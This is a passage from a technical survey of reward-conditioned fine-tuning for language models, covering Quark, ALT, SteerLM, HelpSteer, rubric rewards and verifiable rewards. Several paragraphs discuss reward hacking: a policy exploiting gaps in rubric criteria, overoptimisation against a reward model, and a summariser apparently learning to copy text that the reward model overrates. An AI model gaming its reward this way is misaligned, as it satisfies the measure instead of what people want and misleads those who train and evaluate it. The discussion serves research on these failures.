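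Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries at first, but their quality soon peaked as N grew. The curve for every reward model, including an earlier one trained on only about three quarters of the comparisons, peaked later and at a substantially higher rate of preference over the reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues plot these curves but do not state the value of N at each peak.

ROUGE did worse than the reward models even though it scores each summary against a human-written reference for the same post, while the reward models had only the post. However, the judges came from the same group of labellers whose choices had trained the reward models, and Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this kind of evaluation. The close agreement between labellers and researchers makes this a smaller worry than in 2019. It would take a large shared bias to explain the whole gap, and a preference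 for length is the obvious candidate.

The experiment is closely relevant to quantile-conditioned fine-tuning because best-of-N also uses only the order of the scores. On average, the best of N samples ranks above a fraction N/(N + 1) of everything the model might write for that prompt. For N = 9 this is 90%, which is also the average rank of a text in the top fifth, the group that Quark's best token represents when K = 5. By the same measure, N = 2,048 corresponds to roughly the top thousandth. A single round of Quark is therefore quite weak selection compared with this experiment, although the selection builds up over many rounds of exploration. For training a summariser with Quark, ROUGE would have been a poor score to sort by, and a reward model trained on these comparisons would have been much better.

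Optimizing against a reward model also improves summaries only up to a point. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty and let PPO raise the reward much further, labellers liked the summaries less and less, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

### Checks, reward models and rubrics in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, developers of large language models widely used learned rewards, but they still used hand-written ones too. For mathematics and code, they mostly relied on automatic checks. A program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call training with these rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) credits DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek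 released in 2025, with demonstrating how much this method can improve a model's reasoning.

Such a check, like ROUGE, compares the model's output with a reference. But an arithmetic problem has one right answer, so an output that matches it is correct, while a post has many good summaries, most of which share few words with the reference. Even in mathematics, a check covers only part of what developers want. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they may also want to reward style, consistency or the length of the reasoning, and that verifying an answer does not settle how much each of these should count.

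Sorting attempts into quantiles also adds little when the reward is a pass-or-fail check. If 70% of the attempts pass and K = 5, the top three groups contain only passes and the fourth is half passes. The attempts in the top group are no better than those in the next two, so five reward tokens carry hardly more information than two would. Quantiles are more useful where quality comes in degrees, as in open-ended writing.

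For open-ended answers, developers choose mainly between preference reward models and rubrics. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes preference reward models as broadly applicable but opaque, and as dependent on a supply of human preferences. A rubric is a list of written criteria for a good answer. A language model acting as judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

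r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. Suppose that a rubric for a question about leaving a lease early gives weight 3 to explaining the notice period, 2 to mentioning the deposit and 1 to being brief. An answer that is brief and explains the notice period but forgets the deposit scores (3 + 1)/6 = 0.67. *DR Tulu* (2025), the report on a model that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations, uses a separate rubric for each question and lets the judge award half marks.

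Large developers appear to use similar methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese companies. DeepSeek-V4's developers report using rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify, together with a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement as text. GLM-5's developers judge chat and role-play by criteria such as creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. According to the survey, companies often document these practices only in part, so it is hard to say how much of the training relies on each kind of reward.

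Many systems combine the approaches. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, describes a study that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and got better results than either method alone. Learned rewards replaced ROUGE in training models to summarize, where people's choices turned out to be a much better guide than the formula. But developers have kept the hand-written reward for tasks where a program can test the result itself, and have relied on it more since DeepSeek-R1.

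A rubric-based reward is partly hand-written and partly learned. Someone writes the criteria in advance, but a trained network decides whether an answer meets them. The criteria can also be learned. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model on human preferences to write a rubric for each question. Research agents trained with these rubrics outperformed agents trained with general rubrics written by people or with rubrics from GPT-5 on the one benchmark where the study compared them.

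Written criteria are easier to inspect than a reward model's weights, but a policy can still exploit whatever the criteria leave out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models before and after training on rubrics. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without a rubric preferred the original. The gains were concentrated in criteria about whether the answer contains something, such as completeness. A stronger judge did not prevent this exploitation when the rubric omitted an important fault, much as the 2019 instructions to labellers had omitted copying.

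## Quark with a reward model trained on human preferences

Abadal Lloret and colleagues ran the experiment that Lu and colleagues had suggested. They trained a Quark model to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The reward model scored the Quark model's summaries higher than a PPO model's, but GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, usually preferred the PPO model's summaries.

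### The experiment

The policy was GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. CarperAI, which developed the trlX training software, had already fine-tuned it to imitate the posters' own summaries and had trained both the reward model and the PPO model. The experiment therefore compares a new Quark run with another team's finished PPO model.

Training took ten rounds. In each round, the code drew 2,048 posts at random, and the policy wrote 96 summaries of each post, with a limit of 64 tokens per summary. The reward model scored the summaries, and the code sorted each post's 96 into five quantiles by score. It then picked two summaries at random from each quantile, ten per post. The policy trained on these with the matching reward token in front of the post. The code left out summaries that hit the token limit. From the second round on, the policy wrote its summaries with the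 top quantile's reward token in front of the post.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues used no KL penalty for summarisation. They found that its weight had little effect on the summaries, and without it they did not have to keep the reference model in memory. They kept a small entropy term, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. But when they trained GPT-2 to be less toxic, they needed the KL penalty to stop it from writing harmless gibberish. They suspect that the summariser was more stable because it had already learned a clearly defined task, while GPT-2 had only a few words to continue. Lu and colleagues had found that removing the penalty did little harm even on toxicity, so its importance may depend on details of the training run.

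### Why the ranking has to stay within a post

The original Quark generates one completion per prompt in each round and ranks the completions of all prompts together. Abadal Lloret and colleagues sampled many summaries per post to compute the quantiles separately for each post, which they report was "crucial for training". They give no figures for the pooled version and do not explain why it failed.

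The likely reason is the constant C(x), which comparisons within a prompt cannot determine. For example, suppose there are two posts, A and B, with four summaries each, and K = 2.

| Summary | Score | Token, pooled | Token, per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 3.0 | 2 | 1 |
| A, second | 3.4 | 2 | 1 |
| A, third | 3.8 | 2 | 2 |
| A, fourth | 4.2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, first | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, second | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
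| B, third | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| B, fourth | 1.3 | 1 | 2 |

With pooled quantiles, every summary of post A gets token 2 and every summary of post B gets token 1. The policy's input already includes the post, so the token adds no information, and training on these labels amounts to imitating all of the policy's own summaries regardless of quality. When the policy then explores with token 2 in front of post B, it receives a combination that never occurred in training, and nothing in its training has taught it to respond with a better summary than before. With per-prompt quantiles, token 2 marks the better half of the summaries of each post, so the policy can learn what the better halves have in common.

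Each of B's scores is 2.9 below the corresponding score for A. Adding 2.9 to all of B's scores would make the pooled tokens match the per-prompt ones without changing the Bradley–Terry loss for any comparison within a post. The pooled tokens therefore depend on an offset that the training data did not determine. The problem is less severe if the gap is smaller. If B's scores were only 0.8 below A's, three of A's summaries and one of B's would be in the top half, and the token would depend on quality as well as on the post.

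Real differences between posts cause the same problem. Suppose A is short and clear, and people would prefer all four of its summaries to any summary of B. The policy has no control over which post it summarizes, so a signal that A is easier does not help it write a better summary of B.

This explanation is an inference that Abadal Lloret and colleagues did not test. They changed the ranking and the number of samples per post at the same time, and the extra samples may have helped on their own. Sampling 96 summaries per post but still pooling them would show how much the ranking matters.

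Some indirect support comes from Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial on training a summariser with CarperAI's software. It warns that the raw reward scores have high variance. Its PPO code therefore scores each summary relative to the human-written summary of the same post:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − r(x, h)

where h is the human-written summary. Both scores contain C(x), so the constant cancels. Rafailov and colleagues explain why such a baseline matters in PPO even though C(x) does not change the best policy: without it, the updates can vary so much that training becomes unstable.

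Quark could also rank these differences across all posts, but then every summary the policy wrote for a post with a careless human summary would get a high score. Ranking within each post avoids this dependence on a single human summary.

### Why pooling worked for toxicity

Pooling caused no such trouble when the reward was a toxicity score. The Perspective API uses one fixed scale, so a score means much the same after any prompt. GPT-2's completions of a single prompt also vary widely in toxicity, often even when the prompt is harmless. Completions of a typical prompt can therefore fall into several quantiles, so the quantile token gives the policy information that the prompt does not.

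Prompts still differ in how often they lead to insults, so pooling gives some prompts few examples in the top group. But the policy can learn what the top token means from other prompts, because the token refers to the same property for every prompt. Lu and colleagues relied on this, and Abadal Lloret and colleagues kept pooled quantiles for their toxicity experiment.

### The cost of ranking within a post

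Per-prompt quantiles require many more samples, because each summary has to be ranked against others of the same post, and a handful gives only a rough rank. For example, a summary might be better than 80% of what the policy would write for a post. If the code ranks it against n random summaries of that post, the share it beats has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is 18 percentage points for n = 5 and 4 points for n = 96.

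Over ten rounds, the policy generated nearly two million summaries, and training used at most 205,000 of them. Eight graphics cards could generate a round's 196,608 summaries in about ten minutes, and each round of training took another three to four hours on two larger cards. The reward model also had to score every summary, including those the code then discarded.

Per-prompt ranking also discards information about how good a post's summaries are overall. The best fifth of a post's 96 summaries get the top token even if all 96 are poor, and the worst fifth get the bottom token even if all 96 are excellent. The ranking also discards the size of the differences between summaries. When the 96 are almost equally good, the quantiles mostly reflect errors in the reward model, yet the policy trains on them as much as on clear differences. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models were often wrong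 about pairs of good summaries, and per-prompt ranking depends on similar distinctions.

The meaning of the tokens also changes during training. Most posts came up only once in the ten rounds, so their summaries were compared only with others from the same version of the policy. A summary with the lowest token in the last round may therefore be better than one with the top token in the first. This does no obvious harm, because users only need the top token, but the lower tokens do not reliably indicate bad summaries.

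### Comparing summaries of different posts

Sun and colleagues propose comparing completions across prompts, which could supply the missing information. In their analysis, a network scores each completion from a joint embedding of the prompt and completion (a list of numbers that represents the text), so the Bradley–Terry loss works even when the two completions answer different prompts.

In the example of posts A and B, the scores imply that A's worst summary (3.0) would beat B's best (1.3) in 85% of comparisons. If the two posts' summaries were equally good, B's scores should all be 2.9 higher, and B's best summary would beat A's worst 77% of the time. A modest number of labels would reveal the mistake, and training on them would bring the two sets of scores closer together.

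Sun and colleagues argue that cross-prompt comparisons are better in theory, and tested them as part of more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two data sets. For summaries, the labelling would probably be slower, because labellers would have to read two posts for each comparison. The question is also less clear, because a labeller has to decide whether a decent summary of a rambling post is better than a good summary of a simple one. The instructions would have to specify whether to allow for the difficulty of the post.

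Pooled quantiles would suit summarising poorly even with better constants, because easy posts would still fill the top group. Better constants would be more useful alongside per-prompt ranking, where a designer could rank the summaries within each post and leave out posts for which even the best summary is bad.

### A higher reward but fewer wins

Abadal Lloret and colleagues evaluated the models on posts held out from training. The last two rows of the table are for variants that use words instead of reward tokens. Perplexity here is calculated with the starting model, so a low value means the text is close to what that model would have written.

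| Model | Reward score | Mean length | Perplexity | Training posts | Wins against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.89 | 31 | 1.96 | – | – |
| Human summaries | 2.89 | 33 | 11.84 | – | – |
| PPO | 3.38 | 68 | 2.29 | 116,000 | – |
| Quark | 3.52 | 49 | 1.82 | 19,000 | 36% |
| Labels such as "Excellent" | 3.58 | 46 | 2.20 | 19,000 | 50% |
| Comments by GPT-3.5 | 2.82 | 33 | 2.22 | 12,000 | 33% |

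Quark got a higher reward than PPO with about a sixth as many posts. Abadal Lloret and colleagues present this as greater efficiency, but they count posts rather than summaries, and Quark generated 96 summaries of each post it used. Unlabelled Reddit posts are also easy to obtain. The number of human comparisons would matter more to a developer, and Quark did not reduce that number, because it used CarperAI's existing reward model.

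The models all summarised the same posts, so C(x) cancels when one average score is subtracted from another. Quark's average is 0.14 higher than PPO's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring summary, given that difference in reward model scores, is 53%, which is close to a tie.

However, when Abadal Lloret and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare the two models' summaries of 1,000 posts, it preferred Quark's in only 36% of cases. The margin of error for a sample that size is about three percentage points. On 100 news articles, which neither model had trained on, Quark won 40% of comparisons.

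### Does the judge favour length?

PPO's summaries were on average 18 tokens longer than Quark's and about twice as long as the human ones. A judge that favours long summaries could therefore prefer PPO even if people would not. Abadal Lloret and colleagues left out summaries that hit the token limit, partly to reduce the effect of GPT-4's preference for length.

They took their judging prompt from Rafailov and colleagues, who had compared GPT-4's judgements with people's on the same task. Rafailov and colleagues first asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the important information. It chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they added a second prompt that also asked which summary was more concise. The table shows how often three models beat a PPO model set to write its most probable tokens. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly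 on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

| Model compared with PPO | People | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Imitation of human summaries | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO with more random sampling | 17% | 13% | 12% |

In all three comparisons and with both prompts, GPT-4 chose PPO's opponent less often than people did, by 4 to 16 percentage points. With the simple prompt, it preferred PPO to DPO, while people preferred DPO. If the same gap applied to Quark, people would have preferred Quark's summaries in roughly 40% to 52% of cases. This correction is rough because the human samples were small (122 responses for the imitation model) and the PPO models in the two studies may have differed. It suggests that GPT-4 exaggerated Quark's loss, but it gives little reason to think that Quark won.

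Length does not explain the other results either. The model trained with labels such as "Excellent" tied with PPO, although its summaries were slightly shorter than Quark's. The model trained on GPT-3.5's comments barely improved on the starting model. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the starting model's 51% of the time and to PPO's 33% of the time. Quark's 36% against PPO is within the margin of error of that 33%, although its summaries were one and a half times as long and scored far higher on the reward model. If GPT-4 mainly rewarded length, Quark should have done noticeably better than the model trained on comments.

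### Does the reward model favour the wrong summaries?

The other explanation is reward misspecification, in which the reward model scores some feature too highly and Quark learns to produce it. Copying is a plausible candidate, given what happened in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment. In one published example, a woman says she hasn't told her parents about her boyfriend and asks for advice and encouraging stories. Quark's summary combines sentences from the post and ends "I really need that right now". In the post, "that" refers to the advice and stories, but the summary doesn't mention them, so the reader can't tell what she needs.

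The model's Hugging Face page, *ALT-Quark model*, has another example, a post about a young man going to a party where he will see an old crush. The summary is just the post's title and one of its sentences, copied almost word for word, including the error "what to do to so this goes great".

Quark's low perplexity is consistent with copying. Under the starting model, Quark's summaries had lower perplexity than the starting model's own, as one would expect if Quark copied sentences from the post, because copied sentences are easy to predict when the post is in the input. But safe, conventional text also has low perplexity, so this result does not prove that Quark copied often.

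Two examples cannot show how common copying was, and the model trained with verbal labels copied in one of them too. Its summary of the post about the boyfriend also contains a made-up reason for the parents' objection, that they do not know him yet, while the poster expects them to object to his background. Abadal Lloret and colleagues did not measure copying or factual errors across the test set.

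On balance, the results suggest that Quark's summaries had a fault the reward model missed, and that GPT-4's bias made the loss look larger. Asking people to compare the Quark and PPO summaries, and correcting for length as Stiennon and colleagues did, would test this. Abadal Lloret and colleagues did not run such a comparison, and no later study appears to have repeated their Quark experiment with human judges or a newer language model.

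### Labels that already have a meaning

Abadal Lloret and colleagues proposed replacing Quark's reward tokens with words, a method they call ALT (ALignment with Textual feedback). For summaries, the five quantiles became "Excellent", "Good", "Mediocre", "Bad" and "Horrible". They kept the same reward model and training procedure.

The reward score rose from 3.52 to 3.58, and the win rate against PPO rose from 36% to 50%. The model also reached high rewards in fewer rounds. Unlike a new reward token, the word "Excellent" already has a meaning from pretraining, so the policy has less to learn.

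The gain in wins is surprisingly large for such a small gain in reward. One possible explanation is that Quark's top token can only come to mean "what the reward model scores highly", while the word "Excellent" also evokes qualities that the language model associates with excellent writing, including some that the reward model overlooks. If so, using words would offer some protection against a faulty reward. Abadal Lloret and colleagues did not test this. They also compared the two models with PPO rather than with each other, so the size of the gap depends on how GPT-4 judged PPO's long summaries.

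In another variant, GPT-3.5 wrote a free-form comment of up to ten words on each summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the policy trained with the comment in place of the label. After six rounds, the policy's reward score was slightly below the starting model's. Abadal Lloret and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 give contradictory comments on the same summary, and they think this may have left the policy without a clear signal.

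### Dialogue with labels from GPT-3.5

The same paper also trains a model with 2.8 billion parameters to answer users' questions. The questions came from a data set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, but GPT-3.5 labeled the answers used for training as one of four types: "Harmless and very helpful", "Harmless and helpful", "Harmless and not helpful" or "Harmful". In each of 20 rounds, the policy generated 20 answers to each of 2,048 questions and trained on up to eight of them.

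GPT-3.5 assigns these labels by judging each answer by itself, so they are not quantiles, and there is no constant to remove. All the answers to a question can get the same label. But the groups may differ greatly in size, and a question provides no example of a very helpful answer if the policy never writes one for it.

During training, the number of answers that GPT-3.5 labelled harmless and very helpful rose by 49%, and the number it labelled harmful fell by 50%. The final model gave fewer harmful answers than a DPO model. It also did better than a version of SteerLM, a method that puts numerical ratings into the prompt.

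These figures show that the policy learned how GPT-3.5 applied the labels, which is different from learning what people find helpful. GPT-3.5's instructions included ten labelled examples. In one, a user asks how to find out whether his girlfriend is cheating, and a reply asking him to describe the situation in more detail is labelled "Harmless and very helpful". When a user later asked the trained model what to put in his sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, its reply expressed sympathy for his "difficult situation" and asked him to say more. The model had apparently learned to ask for details even when the question was clear. The misspecification here came from a few examples that the researchers had written into the instructions, where it is easier to spot than in the weights of a reward model.

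### Later work on verbal feedback

Abadal Lloret and colleagues presented their results at a conference in November 2024. Later research has built more on the use of words than on the use of quantiles. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on its own answers with a written critique in front of each question. At first they used whatever critiques the answers received. Then, much as in Quark, the model wrote new answers with positive feedback in front of the question, received new critiques of those answers and trained on both.

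In the ideal case, the probability of answer y to question x after positive feedback c is

π(y | x, c) = π₀(y | x) P(c | x, y) / P(c | x)

where P(c | x, y) is the chance that this answer would receive the feedback, and P(c | x) is the average of that chance over the reference model's answers. Quark's formula for the top token is the special case in which the chance is 1 for texts above the cut-off and 0 for the rest.

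Luo and colleagues point out that praise is easier to earn on a simple mathematics problem than on a hard programming task, so scores from different tasks are difficult to combine. Their formula handles one form of this problem. If a strict critic praises every answer to a question half as often, P(c | x, y) and P(c | x) both halve, and the policy stays the same. With pooled quantiles, however, lower scores for every answer to a question can push all of them below the cut-off.

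In pilot experiments, Luo and colleagues' method matched or beat two methods that use numerical rewards. One fine-tunes the model on its best answers. The other, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, which removes C(x) as per-prompt ranking does. Free-form critiques had failed in 2024, and they may have worked here partly because they were more consistent. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained this way may learn to follow critiques even when the critiques are wrong.

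## SteerLM and offline conditional alignment: conditioning on human ratings

Quark generates new texts throughout training and has to score each one with the reward function. Scoring a fixed collection of texts once, then training on it with each text's score in the prompt, takes less compute. Two teams at NVIDIA tried this in 2023. One used scores from a reward model fitted to comparisons, and the other used people's ratings of single answers.

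### Three uses for a reward model's scores

In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on two public sets of comparisons and used it to score about 100,000 existing answers. They rescaled the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which left most of them between −2.5 and 2.5. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on these answers in three ways.

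Filtering alignment keeps only the answers that score above a threshold t:

loss = −log π(y | x) if r(x, y) > t, and 0 otherwise

Hu and colleagues set t to 0, so the model imitated the above-average answers and ignored the rest. Reward-weighted regression trains on every answer but gives a higher score more weight:

loss = −exp(r(x, y)/b) log π(y | x)

They set the constant b to 5. An answer that scores 2.5 then has a weight of 1.65, and one that scores −2.5 has a weight of 0.61, so the model still imitates bad answers quite strongly. Conditional alignment puts the score between the question and the answer as ordinary text, such as "1.3":

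loss = −log π(y | x, r(x, y))

A bad answer in the training data does less harm here, because the model learns to write it after a low score. To generate answers, Hu and colleagues always condition the model on a score of 5.0.

They compared the results with PPO and with plain imitation of the instruction data. GPT-4 gave each model's answers to 160 questions a score out of ten.

| Method | GPT-4's average mark | GPU-hours |
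|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 6.45 | – |
| Filtering alignment | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional alignment | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Conditional alignment matched PPO using about an eleventh of the computing time, although Hu and colleagues had not fully optimised their PPO system. When they ranked the answers by hand, they again found the two methods about equal and ahead of the others.

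Both evaluations have weaknesses. In the judging prompt that Hu and colleagues print, GPT-4 reads all five answers together, with the conditional model's answer first, and the order can affect a judge's scores. The human ranking covered richness, clarity and friendliness but not truth. In one example, when asked how many text messages people send worldwide each minute, the conditional model answered 200 million, while the PPO model gave a daily figure that works out at 49 million a minute. GPT-4 gave the conditional model's answer 9, praising its detail, and the PPO model's answer 7. The results therefore support a tie in the style of answer that readers like, but no conclusion about accuracy.

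The comparison also puts filtering at a disadvantage. If the scores follow a bell curve, the answers above the filter's threshold of 0 average only about 0.8, while the conditional model was asked for 5.0. A stricter filter might have narrowed the gap.

### SteerLM's ratings

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, started from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations in which volunteers had rated single answers. They chose seven of its attributes and converted the ratings into whole numbers from 0 to 9. Each answer then had a label such as

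`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

Training has four steps:

1. A language model learns to write this string from a prompt and its answer. This is the attribute prediction model, which does the job of a reward model.
2. The attribute prediction model labels more conversations, including about 349,000 from a data set that has comparisons but no ratings.
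3. A fresh copy of the language model learns to write each answer from the prompt and the string.
4. The fine-tuned model writes new answers to the training prompts, with strings that request a quality of 9. The attribute prediction model rates them, and the model trains on them with the ratings they received.

In the last step, SteerLM labels each new answer with its predicted rating, so an answer requested at quality 9 but rated 6 gets the label 6. As in Quark, a failed attempt becomes a correctly labelled example of mediocre text. But SteerLM samples new answers only once, while Quark explores repeatedly by conditioning on its top token.

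Dong and colleagues tested a 43-billion-parameter model on 80 questions and had GPT-4 score its answers alongside ChatGPT-3.5's. The table gives the model's total score as a percentage of ChatGPT-3.5's.

| Version | Share of ChatGPT-3.5's marks |
|---|---|
| No attribute labels | 79.7% |
| Human ratings as labels | 96.2% |
| Only the 3,400 answers that people rated best | 98.1% |
| Predicted ratings as labels | 102.7% |
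| More conversations, with predicted ratings | 103.7% |
| Second training round on the model's own answers | 104.2% |

Most of the gain came from adding labels to texts the model was already learning from. Predicted ratings also worked better than the human ratings used to train the predictor. Dong and colleagues explain that volunteers misread instructions and differ in strictness, and that a network fitted to many volunteers' ratings averages out these inconsistencies.

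SteerLM's second training round added only half a point, whereas Quark did far worse without exploration. This may be because Quark's first pool contained only GPT-2's output, while SteerLM's data already included many good answers by people and other models.

Twelve volunteers also ranked the answers without knowing which model had written them. Their rankings imply that people would choose SteerLM over ChatGPT-3.5 about 59% of the time, but the margins of error overlap and SteerLM's answers were 60% longer. Abadal Lloret and colleagues found that their own version of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity. They obtained both the ratings and the training answers differently, so the result may not apply to the original.

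### What the HelpSteer ratings added

In Open Assistant, creativity and humour were poor predictors of an answer's quality rating, with correlations of 0.34 and −0.10. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, therefore paid about 200 people to rate 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence, but only about 0.25 with complexity and with verbosity. Annotators rated each answer by itself, so the work grows in proportion to the number of answers, whereas comparing every pair takes 6 judgements for four answers and 36 for nine.

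Trained on these ratings and Open Assistant's, a 70-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 7.54 out of ten on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 marks. A PPO model scored 7.21 and took five times as much computation. People preferred SteerLM's answers to the PPO model's 63% of the time. But the PPO model's reward came from a different data set, so the comparison tests the data as well as the method. Without the HelpSteer attributes, SteerLM's score fell to 6.9, below PPO's, so the new ratings mattered at least as much as the conditioning.

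Separate attributes also help reduce bias towards length, which Stiennon and colleagues' reward model learned. A model that receives verbosity as a separate label is less likely to treat length as part of helpfulness, although annotators may still rate long answers as more helpful.

### One answer with three labels

Suppose a user asks how to remove a stripped screw, and a model answers, "Put a rubber band over the head, press hard and turn slowly." The table shows three labels this answer might get and how each would change. The numbers are invented.

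| Label | This answer | If every score for this question rose by 1 | If the other answers were better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward score | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Ratings from 0 to 4 | Helpfulness 3, correctness 4, coherence 4, complexity 0, verbosity 0 | The same | The same |
| Per-prompt quantile | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The third column shows the effect of the constant C(x). In conditional alignment, the same raw score can therefore stand for different quality on different prompts. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that ratings avoid this because they put answers to all prompts on one scale. But ratings are comparable only to the extent that raters apply the same standards, and a rater may be more lenient when the question is hard.

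A quantile is unaffected by the constant, but it describes an answer only relative to the others in its group. It also separates answers that share a rating. Coherence ratings in HelpSteer2 average 3.64 out of 4, so most answers get the top rating and the label barely distinguishes them. Quantiles would still split these answers into equal groups, even if the differences between them were mostly noise.

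### Requests above anything in the data

Hu and colleagues requested a score of 5.0, which is five standard deviations above the average. If the scores were normally distributed, the expected number of answers that good among 100,000 would be 0.03. The real distribution may have a longer tail, but the model can have been trained on few such examples, if any.

If no training text has the requested label, the formula that Luo and colleagues use for conditioning is undefined, because it divides by the label's probability, which is zero. The model's output then depends on how the network generalises from the scores in its training data. Since the score is ordinary text, the network may learn that larger numbers go with better answers and continue the pattern, but the loss does not require this.

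Hu and colleagues report, without giving figures, that requesting a score of 5.0, which is outside the usual range, worked better than requesting one within it. In their published example, about improving time management, the model gives a list of useful advice at 5.0, asks what the user needs to do at 0.0, and writes a garbled request for Python code at −5.0. The answers improve as the requested score rises, but one example can't show how far this pattern holds. Plotting the requested score against the score the answers received, and against human ratings, would test it. Hu and colleagues list text outside the training data as a problem their method does not address.

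Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe a more general difficulty in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They argue that a user can condition a predictive model only on observations, not on the facts behind them, and that the model infers what most probably produced those observations. By the same reasoning, a score of 5.0 asks for text that the reward model would rate at 5.0, which could be an excellent answer or one that the reward model badly overrates.

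Quantile labels rule out such requests. With K = 5, a fifth of the texts carry the top label by construction, and there is no sixth label. But the user also can't request anything better than the top fifth, so further improvement depends on new, better texts.

Ratings have a maximum too, but a combination of ratings can be missing from the data even if each rating occurs. In 2023, Wang and colleagues requested 4 on all five HelpSteer attributes, although complexity and verbosity averaged about 1.5 in the data. This worked well, but with HelpSteer2, whose answers are three times as long, requesting 2 on complexity and verbosity gave better results than requesting 4. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem in SteerLM's second round by using only combinations that occurred in their data.

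### Letting the user set the trade-off

PPO needs a single number, so someone has to decide in advance how much each attribute counts. For their PPO model, Wang and colleagues used

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Suppose a child and a physics student both ask why the sky is blue, and two answers have these invented ratings:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Score |
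|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain sentences | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 6.15 |
| A page on how air scatters light | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7.60 |

The page gets the higher score regardless of who asks, so training on this reward favours it even for the child. To change that, the developer would have to choose new weights and train again. A SteerLM user can request low complexity and verbosity for the child and higher values for the student from the same model. With a scalar reward token, such as Quark's, the user can only request a higher or lower score on one fixed mixture of attributes.

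How closely the model's output matches the requested value depends on the attribute. Requesting higher verbosity lengthened the HelpSteer model's answers from 422 to 1,125 characters on average, but requesting higher complexity raised their reading level only from grade 8.5 to 9.1. In Dong and colleagues' test on 100 provocative prompts, requesting the maximum toxicity instead of the minimum raised the Perspective API's average score from 0.06 to 0.10. Such a control can be misused, so Dong and colleagues suggest letting ordinary users set only some of the attributes.

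### Training the model to obey the label

Ordinary SteerLM training never checks whether an answer has the ratings the user requested. Wang and colleagues addressed this with SteerLM 2.0, which samples ten answers to each prompt and weights them by how well they fit the request. Write a for the requested ratings, π₀ for a model trained without labels and q for the original SteerLM model. The weight of answer y is

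w(y) = P(a | x, y) π₀(y | x) / q(y | x, a)

divided by the sum of the weights for that prompt. The numerator is the target that Bayes' rule gives, and the denominator corrects for the fact that q wrote the samples. To get P(a | x, y), they turn each predicted rating into a distribution around it, so that a prediction of 3 gives 3 a high probability and 1 almost none.

Suppose two sampled answers are equally likely under both π₀ and q, and their probabilities of having the requested ratings are 0.6 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The update subtracts each answer's current share, which is 0.5 at the start, leaving +0.25 and −0.25, so training makes the first answer more probable and the second less probable. Quark and the original SteerLM never directly lower an answer's probability.

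The results were mixed. All the models below are based on the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and a GPT-4 model judged all three tests.

| Model | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 7.96 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Repeated DPO | 8.09 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, after two rounds | 8.28 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

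SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT Bench, which Wang and colleagues also used to choose which version of each model to keep. On the other two tests, it did no better than plain imitation. They suggest that it does well on MT Bench because the questions contain several requirements at once. The evidence is too limited to rank conditioning above PPO or DPO when all three use the same ratings.

### Reward tokens combined with GRPO

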